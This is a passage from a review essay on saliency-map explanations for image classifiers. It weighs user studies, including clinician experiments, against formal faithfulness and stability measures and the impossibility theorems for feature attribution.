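| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The largest benefit was on huskies and wolves, where people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave significant gains. On the leaves, the significant gains came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The ranking probably changed because a coarse heat map is enough to show that a model relies on snow, but a finer map is needed to show veins and leaf edges.

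No method beat the baseline on the foxes. Grad-CAM, the best method for the dogs, had the lowest score of all, although the differences in this task were not significant.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control scores only weakly support this, since they are slightly below 1 in two tasks and slightly above 1 in the third. The scores do show that the gains on the dogs came from what the real maps revealed about the model.

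### Why more faithful maps did not help more

Colin and colleagues tested whether the fox maps failed because they were unfaithful. They scored faithfulness with a deletion test like the one Anani and colleagues used. The fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the others. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful. Overall, the relationship between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative.

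This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses explanation methods by their deletion scores. However, the comparison covers only six methods on three sets of images, which is too few to establish that faithfulness makes maps less useful. The deletion test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, with the same weaknesses as other tests that blank out pixels. So the result counts more against the test than against faithfulness, since a map has to reflect the model in some way to help anyone predict it.

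Colin and colleagues also tested whether simpler maps were more useful, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Simpler maps tended to be more useful for the dogs, but the result for the leaves was unclear, and complexity could not explain the failure on the foxes.

Their preferred explanation is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts did. For the foxes, a map might highlight the ears whichever answer the model gives. A person then knows that the ears matter, but not whether the model responds to their width, their shape or something else. Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and for the foxes the regions were very similar with every method. The explanation is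 plausible but not proven, because the three tasks differ in many other ways.

If this view is right, a saliency map's stability cannot show that the map is useful. A certificate can guarantee that the highlights will stay on a fox's ears, but people cannot learn from it what the model detects in them.

### Why the task matters more than the method

Müller found the same unevenness across 68 studies from 52 publications, all of which measured people's performance rather than their opinions. Of the 47 studies that compared giving people saliency maps with giving them no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found that the maps made people do worse. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can find different effects in different conditions. Müller warns against reading much into them, since they don't reflect the size of the effects.

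The task explained more of the variation. Maps often helped people judge the model, most consistently when they had to detect that it relied on something it should not. In two studies, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale and more willing to recommend a sound one, though they did not fully reject the biased one. AI developers said in interviews they used maps to form and check hypotheses about what their models had learned.

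Maps rarely helped when people had to judge the image itself. They did not make people better at sorting everyday objects, and they usually did not make experts better at reading medical scans. In one study, they led physicians to see disease in healthy patients. The exception was teaching, where learners who got maps as feedback while studying similar-looking categories did better on a later test without maps.

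Müller concludes that the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little influence compared with the task. Still, of the 38 studies that used more than one kind of saliency map, 18 found differences, 9 found none, and the rest did not report a comparison. One of the clearest differences was in chess, where one kind of map helped experienced players choose better moves, while two others made their choices worse because those maps highlighted too few or too many positions.

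The quality of the maps also mattered less than one might expect. When people estimated the age of a face with help from a model, they were no less accurate with distorted maps than with normal ones. In another study, well-placed highlights made people agree with the model whether or not it was right. A map that looks sensible can therefore lead people to accept a wrong answer.

Saliency maps have had successes that skeptics should not dismiss. Folke and colleagues (2021) used natural adversarial images, unaltered photographs that fool a classifier. Maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes on these images more than its ordinary mistakes. Müller, following related work, suggests that a map can show people that a model may struggle with a picture they find easy. But when the classifier was right, the maps did not help, or even did harm. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020),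 maps helped people notice which features a model was responding to. Researchers designed saliency maps for this task, which is much like that of an engineer looking for watermarks in a hospital's X-rays.

Saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps or other kinds of explanation. Adding information about what the model had detected in a highlighted region, for instance by showing similar examples, helped in every study that tested this.

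### A map designed to give away the answer

If saliency maps fail to help people because attribution methods are poor, a perfect map should help them. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with artificial "oracle" maps, which they drew according to simple rules to point people to the right answer. They divided 43 people with experience in machine learning among seven groups. One group had no maps, and the others had SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle maps, either only while they studied the examples or during the test as well.

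In one task, people compared two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. Im and colleagues had trained one on mislabelled images, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. For each of 12 new images, people chose the model more likely to be right, and also answered three general questions about which model to use. When a model detected a train or bus, its oracle map highlighted a vehicle if there was one. Otherwise the map highlighted some other object. If both models gave the same answer, the more confident one had brighter highlights. The difference between the two maps always indicated the correct choice.

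People without maps scored 67.8 percent. Those who had the oracle maps during the test scored 75.6 percent, which was not a significant improvement. In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Scores were 56.9 percent without maps and 68.1 percent with the oracle maps, and this difference was not significant either.

The study is too small for these results to show that perfect maps are useless. Each group had only about six people, and in the first task an improvement of less than about 17 points would not have been statistically significant. The margins of error also appear to be calculated as if every answer were independent, although each person gave many answers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

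Anyone who had worked out the rules would have got all 12 image questions right, and so scored at least 80 percent even with every general question wrong. The average score with the oracle maps was below that, so at least some people did not work out the maps' simple code. Their written comments support this, since people interpreted the same highlights in widely different ways.

The comments also suggest that a map can direct attention away from something obvious. In the blurring task, 5 of the 6 people without maps noticed that blurring did not change the model's answer when the model had found no train or bus, compared with 4 of the 12 with oracle maps and 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. In the first task, however, 5 of the 12 people with oracle maps noticed how one of the models responded to cars, compared with 1 of the 6 without maps.

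### What happens when clinicians use the maps

Experiments with clinicians are the most relevant evidence for a hospital. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 such experiments published up to November 2025, 37 of which included saliency maps or other attributions. Clinicians tended to rate the maps as clear and trustworthy, but the more rigorous studies found little or no improvement in diagnosis beyond what the AI's prediction achieved alone.

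The review's overall figures look better than this, with 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on clinical decisions reporting a positive one. However, these studies cover every kind of explanation, and some credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the AI. In one, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when they also had SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of them changed for the worse.

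Adding detail to an explanation can make people's decisions worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, including maps that located the tumour. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest form of AI support.

Results from working hospitals conflict. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during routine work on suspected COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres that used an explainable system. Both studies evaluated the whole system, so they give little information about the maps alone.

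Maps could also be useful if they helped clinicians reject bad advice. In the largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found on this point, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heat maps did not make them less likely to follow incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers had designed the heat maps by hand, so a faulty attribution method cannot explain the result. An eye-tracking study also found that physicians did not look more closely at explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

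Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found the opposite. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, then with both the advice and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers had secretly altered 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it before making their own decision, and in 17.8 percent when they also had the maps. The benefit was largest for the least experienced radiologists.

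This is the best recent evidence in favour of saliency maps, but there are two reasons for caution. The radiologists always saw the maps last, when they had more practice with the cases and with an AI that was often wrong. The researchers also altered the recommendations rather than the network, so the maps presumably still reflected the network's original output, and a radiologist could have noticed that the map and the advice did not match. When the network itself is wrong, the map may match the bad advice well, because both come from the same network.

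Other positive results have similar limits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with Grad-CAM, but they had always read the same scans without the maps first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers saw a heat map and then the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was right, they were significantly more accurate after seeing both than with the plain image, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the map from the effect of the diagnosis.

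A larger experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did compare AI support with and without explanations. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 percent without explanations to 82.7 percent with them; 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is small but credible, though an ordinary saliency map might not produce it, because the researchers had designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's.

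The results may be weak partly because explanations make people trust the AI more without helping them tell when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who read written explanations followed the AI more often, but the increase was at least as large for incorrect predictions as for correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Participants who saw only the prediction were already fairly good at judging when to follow it.

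### The reply from the formal side

Researchers who favour certificates can point out that experiments with people also have serious weaknesses. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, examined 607 papers that included such experiments. Most reported too little for others to reproduce the work, or lacked a baseline or a placebo explanation like Colin and colleagues' control maps. The participants and tasks were often unlike real users and their work. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that results from different experiments are hard to compare.

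The medical studies are no better. The median study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had 10 clinicians, and about 60 percent of the studies had a high risk of bias. The studies differed too much to combine in a meta-analysis. With so few clinicians, a null result may mean only that the benefit was too small to detect.

The results also depend heavily on the task. Grad-CAM succeeded with the dogs but not with the foxes, so a hospital would need a new experiment for each task, and perhaps another whenever it updates the model or hires less experienced staff. A certificate also has to be recomputed for a new model, but it does not depend on who reads the map.

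The formal side's most important argument is that experiments with people can miss rare and deliberate failures. Each person in the experiment by Colin and colleagues was tested on 21 images per task. If a map misleads people on 1 percent of images, 21 images chosen at random will include none of them about 81 percent of the time, and an attacker needs only one. Adding participants does not help if they all see the same images. An experiment can measure how people do on average with the maps they are given, while a certificate covers every change to the input within its limit.

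People who favour experiments can accept all this and still reply that a certificate is independent of the reader only because it leaves the reader out. If a map does not help a radiologist diagnose cancer, proving that it is stable will not make it help. Better experiments would fix most of the weaknesses that Pičulin and colleagues list, but no proof about pixels can establish what a person will learn from them. Experiments could also include attacked images, though never all of them.

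The formal argument is strongest where maps have already proved useful. An engineer who uses a saliency map to discover that a classifier relies on snow instead of wolves has a reason to care whether someone could have moved the highlights to the animal. Most experiments cannot show how such an attack would affect the engineer, because they use maps that nobody has attacked. Studies that varied robustness, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked people to rate the maps instead of measuring what people could do with them.

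## Whether a stable map can misrepresent the model

A certificate for a saliency map is useful only if the map reflects the model, and stability alone cannot ensure that. A method that highlights the centre of every image is perfectly stable but useless, because it would give the same map for an accurate classifier, a biased one and one that guesses at random. Subhash and colleagues point out that minimising only a map's sensitivity to the input will produce a constant map like this one.

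An audit can give a perfect robustness score to an explanation that assigns zero to every feature. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes a trust score that is a weighted average of robustness and fidelity. To measure robustness, the auditor adds random noise to the input, rescales the old and new attributions so that each set adds up to 1, and measures how far apart they are. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, sometimes returns zero for every feature on overfitted models. Zeros cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, so the auditor first adds a tiny constant to each score, which gives every feature an equal share. If the attributions are still all zero after the noise is added, the measured difference is zero and the explanation gets the highest possible robustness score.

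A map can also depend on the image but hardly at all on the model. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, compared a trained network's maps before and after randomising its final layer. When they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlations between the two sets of maps were only 0.10 to 0.18. When they took absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did for the original gradient maps, the correlations for gradients and Integrated Gradients rose to about 0.6, with or without smoothing, so much of what these maps showed came from the image.

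### Sensitivity and infidelity

Yeh and colleagues accept that the constant map is useless, but reply that one can make a map more stable without moving towards it. They use two measures, which Sarpong and Commey describe as standard. The first, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map $g$ within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|g(x') - g(x)\|$$

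If the Lipschitz condition holds with constant $\lambda$, the largest change in the map within distance $r$ of the input is at most $\lambda r$. This change is also finite for the gradient of a ReLU network, even though that gradient may not satisfy the condition for any finite $\lambda$. It is zero for a constant map.

Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict what the model does when the input changes substantially. Let $I$ be a random perturbation that one subtracts from the input. Then

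$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top g(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $I^\top g(x)$ is the drop in output that the map predicts, and the square bracket is the drop that actually occurs.

Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the perturbation subtracts 1 from one of the two features, chosen at random. The gradient map (3, 1) predicts both drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The map (2, 2) is off by 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1. An all-zero map would score well on stability, but it predicts no change when the real drops are 3 and 1, so its infidelity is $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$.

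The result depends on the choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity for tiny changes to single features. For a full step to a fixed baseline, the best maps have scores that satisfy completeness when multiplied by that step. For random removals with certain weights, the best map gives the Shapley values behind SHAP. Low infidelity therefore means that the map predicts the effect of one kind of change well.

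### How smoothing can improve both

Yeh and colleagues smooth a map by averaging it over nearby inputs $z$ with weights $k(x, z)$. SmoothGrad is the case where the map is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian. The smoothed map $g_k$ cannot be more sensitive than the original maps are on average, because averaging can cancel changes in the individual maps but cannot amplify them.

The more surprising theorem concerns infidelity:

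$$\mathrm{INFD}(g_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(g, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

The constant $C_1$ is the variation in the model's response to the same perturbation at neighbouring inputs, divided by the error from using the neighbours' maps to predict the response at $x$. It is small when the maps vary much more than the model does. The constant $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small when the neighbours' maps err in opposite directions, so that their errors cancel in the average.

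Smoothing is guaranteed to reduce infidelity when $C_2$ is less than $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. If $C_1$ is 0.04, the guarantee holds when $C_2$ is below 0.6. The reduction is relative to the average infidelity of the original maps in the neighbourhood, which Yeh and colleagues expect to be close to the infidelity at $x$.

The theorem is stated for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but the proof works only below 0.25. The denominator reaches zero at 0.25 and is negative beyond that, where the formula would require a squared error to be less than a negative number. The mistake is easy to fix, since the triangle inequality gives a similar bound for any $C_1$ below 1, with $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$ as the denominator.

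An example from the same paper shows how errors can cancel. The model has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) whenever $a - b$ passes a whole number. At $a = 20$ and $b = 11.9$, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives $b$ no credit. At $b = 12.1$, the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1), which gives $b$ all the credit. Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5) everywhere. If $b$ rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the output rises from 16 to 18. The plain gradient at $b = 11.9$ predicts no change, while the averaged gradient correctly predicts a rise of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$.

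The experiments agree with the theorem, although the improvement in infidelity was large only in some cases. This table gives the results for maps multiplied by the image. Yeh and colleagues computed the "square removal" map to minimize infidelity when random squares of the image are removed, and they measured infidelity here in the same way.

| Images | Map | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
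| Handwritten digits | Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 |
| | Smoothed gradient | 0.28 | 1.89 |
| | Square removal | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 1.15 | 15.99 |
| | Smoothed gradient | 1.15 | 13.94 |
| | Square removal | 0.99 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet | Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| | Smoothed gradient | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| | Square removal | 1.33 | 0.04 |

On ImageNet, smoothing halved the sensitivity and barely changed the infidelity. The map with by far the lowest infidelity was also the least stable of the three, so a hospital that chose maps by stability would have rejected it. The sensitivity figures come from 50 random changes per image, and a deliberate attack would probably find higher sensitivity.

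Too much smoothing can also make a map more stable but less faithful to the model. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on handwritten digits from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

### When stability costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gives stable explanations "for free". For other models, averaging the explanation with a kernel makes it strictly more robust but can make it less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

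Tan and Tian's results and those of Yeh and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they measure faithfulness differently. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) shows that, under common settings, Tan and Tian's measure reduces to how closely the explanation matches the model's gradient. Infidelity, the measure Yeh and colleagues use, compares the explanation's predictions with the model's outputs. If faithfulness means matching the gradient at the input, the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, and any smoothing that alters it makes it less faithful.

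In the two-feature model, raising $b$ by 0.05, from 11.9 to 11.95, leaves the output at 16. The plain gradient predicts this correctly, while the smoothed gradient predicts a rise of 0.025. Smoothing therefore makes the prediction worse for this small change, although it improved the prediction for a change of 4. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that the tension is between fidelity at the input itself and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

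Some readers need to know how the model responds to large changes in the input, and others how it responds to tiny ones. A clinician who wonders whether the model would still diagnose cancer without the shadow on the lung is asking about a large change, so a smoothed map may well be the better guide. An engineer looking for patterns that a tiny change can reverse needs to know how the model behaves close to the original input, which smoothing obscures.

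Some mathematical results support the claim that a robust model gives stable maps without further work. Dombrowski and colleagues found that lower curvature tightens the limit on how far a gradient map can move, and Yeh and colleagues show that it also tightens the limit on the map's infidelity. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the gradient's sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. However, infidelity is a squared error in the units of the model's output, and a robust model's output moves less. Infidelity fell by a factor of between five and nine for all eight methods they tested, so much of the improvement may just reflect smaller changes in output to predict. Robust training also often lowers the model's accuracy.

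Other results also depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents a smoothing method that slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores for some explanations but greatly raised scores for "robust faithfulness", a set of measures the paper introduces. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) trains models to keep their top-ranked features stable and reports that their explanations are about as faithful as those of other models. These results suggest that a severe trade-off between stability and faithfulness is avoidable in practice, but they do not show that stability itself makes a map more faithful.

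In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that robust interpretations tend to be faithful, because without robustness several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour. This is a position paper about interpretability in general, and it does not test the claim experimentally.

Their example shows how much depends on the meaning of "robust". A translation model uses a masculine Spanish word for "doctor", and a particular neuron seems responsible. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could therefore respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit every training example, and only unfamiliar sentences, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish between them.

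Surviving that kind of test is real evidence that an interpretation is faithful. A certificate for changes too small to see is much weaker evidence, since every image it covers looks the same. Lee and colleagues also call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. They want claims that an experiment could refute, and the constant map provides no such claim about the model.

People also want interpretations to be consistent from one run to the next, but *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that this can conflict with faithfulness. When features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in loan data, retraining with a different random seed can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that puts the same feature first for both models must be wrong about one of them. The only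 way to avoid this is to leave the two features tied, for example by averaging the scores over many models.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They studied whether importance rankings across a whole dataset stay the same when a model is retrained, so their theorem does not cover a map of one image under small changes. But neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so a hospital that updates its classifier might see highlights move for the same reason.

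### Training maps to look right

Explanation-guided learning might avoid the conflict by training the model until its maps highlight the right things. People mark the relevant part of each training image, and the training rewards the model for using it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether such training changes the model or only its explanations.

The experiment used pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds, with one of three shortcuts that predicted the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a colour cast over the whole image. Robustness here means accuracy after the shortcuts are made random, not resistance to small adversarial changes or stability of the saliency map.

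They compared two kinds of guidance, which had quite different effects. One changes the training images, most successfully by showing the model only the clothes. The other penalises the model when its gradient map highlights the wrong area.

- **Robustness.** Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and penalising the maps by at most 1.6.
- **Plausibility.** Penalising the maps raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothes by up to 14 points on average. Changing the images gave smaller gains.
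- **Fidelity.** Neither kind reliably improved it, on a test similar to the deletion test.

When the background matched the clothing 95 percent of the time, training on clothes alone made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothes, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. In another setting, combining both kinds of guidance improved everything except fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that training shifted the highlights onto the clothes more than it increased the model's reliance on them. Some maps of the unguided network, however, were highly faithful because they highlighted the coloured square the network was using.

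The images are artificial, and for each setting the researchers chose the guidance strength that gave the best accuracy on the randomised test, which probably inflates the robustness figures. Even with this advantage, penalising the maps had only a weak effect. This is a reason to be cautious about methods like that of Singh and colleagues, which train the gradient to resemble the image, because such training can greatly improve the map while barely improving the model.

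### Faithfulness tests that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common tests of fidelity can rank the same explanations in different orders. This complicates the argument so far, which has treated fidelity as measurable. The tests are infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the highlighted features remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop from deleting those features, so a large drop is good.

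In one constructed example, a model with four features gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations of the same prediction, each highlighting the two features it ranks highest.

| Attributions | Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
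|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test because the features interact and each test uses a different combination of them. The attributions in the top row exactly match the effect of removing any single feature. But features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 without the other two, so on their own they are a poor basis for the prediction.

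A proof about one measure therefore does not carry over to the rest. Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing can lower a map's infidelity under their conditions, but the smoothed map could still highlight a less sufficient set of pixels. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting. For example, American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the rules for these notices support some choices about how to test an explanation but leave others open.

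Even a single test can give different results depending on how it removes parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran a deletion test on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The score is the model's average confidence as patches are removed, so lower is better. When they painted the patches black, the six saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. Removing patches at random scored 0.355, so the maps seemed to contain almost no information. When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer so that the model could not use them, the methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, all below the 0.512 for random removal.

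The leading method also changed with the type of removal, but the top two were always so close that this may be chance. The comparison with random removal is more worrying, because a hospital that tested its maps with black patches might discard a method that works, or fail to notice that a more stable one had become less faithful. The model was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, so the exact figures may not apply to a more accurate one.

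### Two models with the same attribution

Even if everyone agreed on a test, there would be limits to what a reader could learn from some attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who uses an attribution to infer how the output would respond if a feature changed. For example, a doctor might ask whether higher blood pressure would raise a patient's predicted risk, or an engineer might ask whether the prediction depends on a watermark.

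Their main theorem has three conditions.

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- **A rich class of models.** The model could have any behaviour of interest near the input and bend freely elsewhere, as neural networks can.

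Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet the first two conditions. The theorem also requires the baseline to include values away from the input, which is almost always true.

The reader has to decide between two hypotheses, say that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of a correct answer when the output rises, and sensitivity the worst-case chance when it falls. (This is the statistician's meaning of sensitivity, unrelated to the measure of map stability.) For any rule that uses only the attribution,

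$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half for each, which achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that the attribution cannot tell apart.

1. Choose a behaviour near the input, such as a rising output, and any number as the target attribution.
2. Build a model that depends only on the feature in question and has the chosen behaviour near the input. By linearity, one can work out the feature's score as if it were the only feature.
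3. By completeness, that score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Bend the model away from the input until this difference equals the target.
4. Do the same for a falling output, with the same target.

Both models now have the same attribution at the input, so any rule that looks only at the attribution must treat them alike.

A simple pair of functions shows the problem. Take

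$$f(t) = t \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of $t = 1$. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives $t$ an attribution of 1 in both. But if $t$ rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to $3.3 - 2.42 = 0.88$. A reader who takes the positive attribution to mean that more of $t$ gives a higher output is right about $f$ and wrong about $g$.

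Measuring stability does not distinguish $f$ from $g$. With the baseline fixed at 0, the attribution at any $t$ is the output there. If the input moves from 1 to $1 + h$, the attribution changes by $h$ for $f$ and by $-h - 2h^2$ for $g$. For small $h$, these changes are almost the same size, so the two attributions are equally stable near $t = 1$. The attributions move in opposite directions, but a stability measure records only how far they move. A certificate for a complete attribution could therefore be just as strong for $g$ as for $f$, and the reader would not learn from it that the models differ.

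Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured outcome. A value near zero does not establish this, because a small change to the rule could still have a large effect in either direction.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training 10 networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the result. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

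The image results are less damaging to saliency maps than they seem, because the features were single pixels, whereas a clinician reads whole regions. A map that is useless for predicting the effect of one pixel might still show which region matters. But the theorem also applies to groups of features, so it rules out any general guarantee for regions too.

### What escapes the theorems

The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, and it distinguishes the two functions. At $t = 1$, the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the model. If the output is flat at the input and climbs steeply a short distance away, the gradient is zero and does not reveal the climb.

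Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*. They call an attribution qualitatively faithful if its sign shows whether the feature pushes the output up or down. For smooth classifiers, every method with this property is qualitatively equivalent to the gradient. But many saliency maps display only the absolute value of the gradient, which is 1 for both $f$ and $g$, so they lose the sign that would distinguish the two models.

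Restricting the class of models also helps, but only if the restriction is severe. For a linear model, all the common methods recover the behaviour exactly, but adding one curved term can make them wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 percent of these models.

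Another theorem applies specifically to stable attributions. As Bilodeau and colleagues recount, Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved in 2022 that continuous attribution methods can fail when people use them to find out how to change a decision. They fail near the boundary between two decisions. To change the result, someone just below an income threshold would have to earn more, and someone just above it would have to earn less. The correct advice therefore switches at the threshold, but a continuous score cannot jump from positive to negative, so advice based on it must be weak or wrong close to the threshold. This zone is wider when the score is more stable.

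The most reliable way around all these results is to test the model directly. If an engineer wants to know whether ten watermark pixels affect a diagnosis, they can change those pixels at random many times and see whether the output moves. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 percent effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. Certifying a single RISE map takes 600,000 runs, thirty times as many. But the number of runs a direct test needs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary separately, so the engineer must already suspect something specific. The theorems also don't apply to proofs that a set of features is sufficient, because the verifier checks the model's behaviour instead of inferring it from a score.

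A map can also be designed to answer a particular question. Yeh and colleagues made images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another on the caption. They asked 16 people to work out from the maps which half each model used. One of the maps had the lowest possible infidelity for removing either half of the image, so it showed almost exactly what people were asked to find. People were right 88 percent of the time with that map and 47 percent with the plain gradient, when guessing would give 50. Smoothing the gradient raised the figure to 50 percent, one more correct answer out of 32.

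## Whether the distance measures match what people see

A guarantee that similar images get similar saliency maps depends on how one measures similarity between images and between maps. Most researchers use simple numerical distances for both. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a new version of Integrated Gradients, uses a typical recent test. The test makes 10 random changes to an image, each altering no value by more than 0.02, and scales every map to length 1. The instability score is the largest distance between the old and new maps, divided by the length of the change. Such distances are easy to compute, but maps that are far apart can look the same to a person, and numerically small differences can lead a clinician to a different decision.

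### How researchers compare maps

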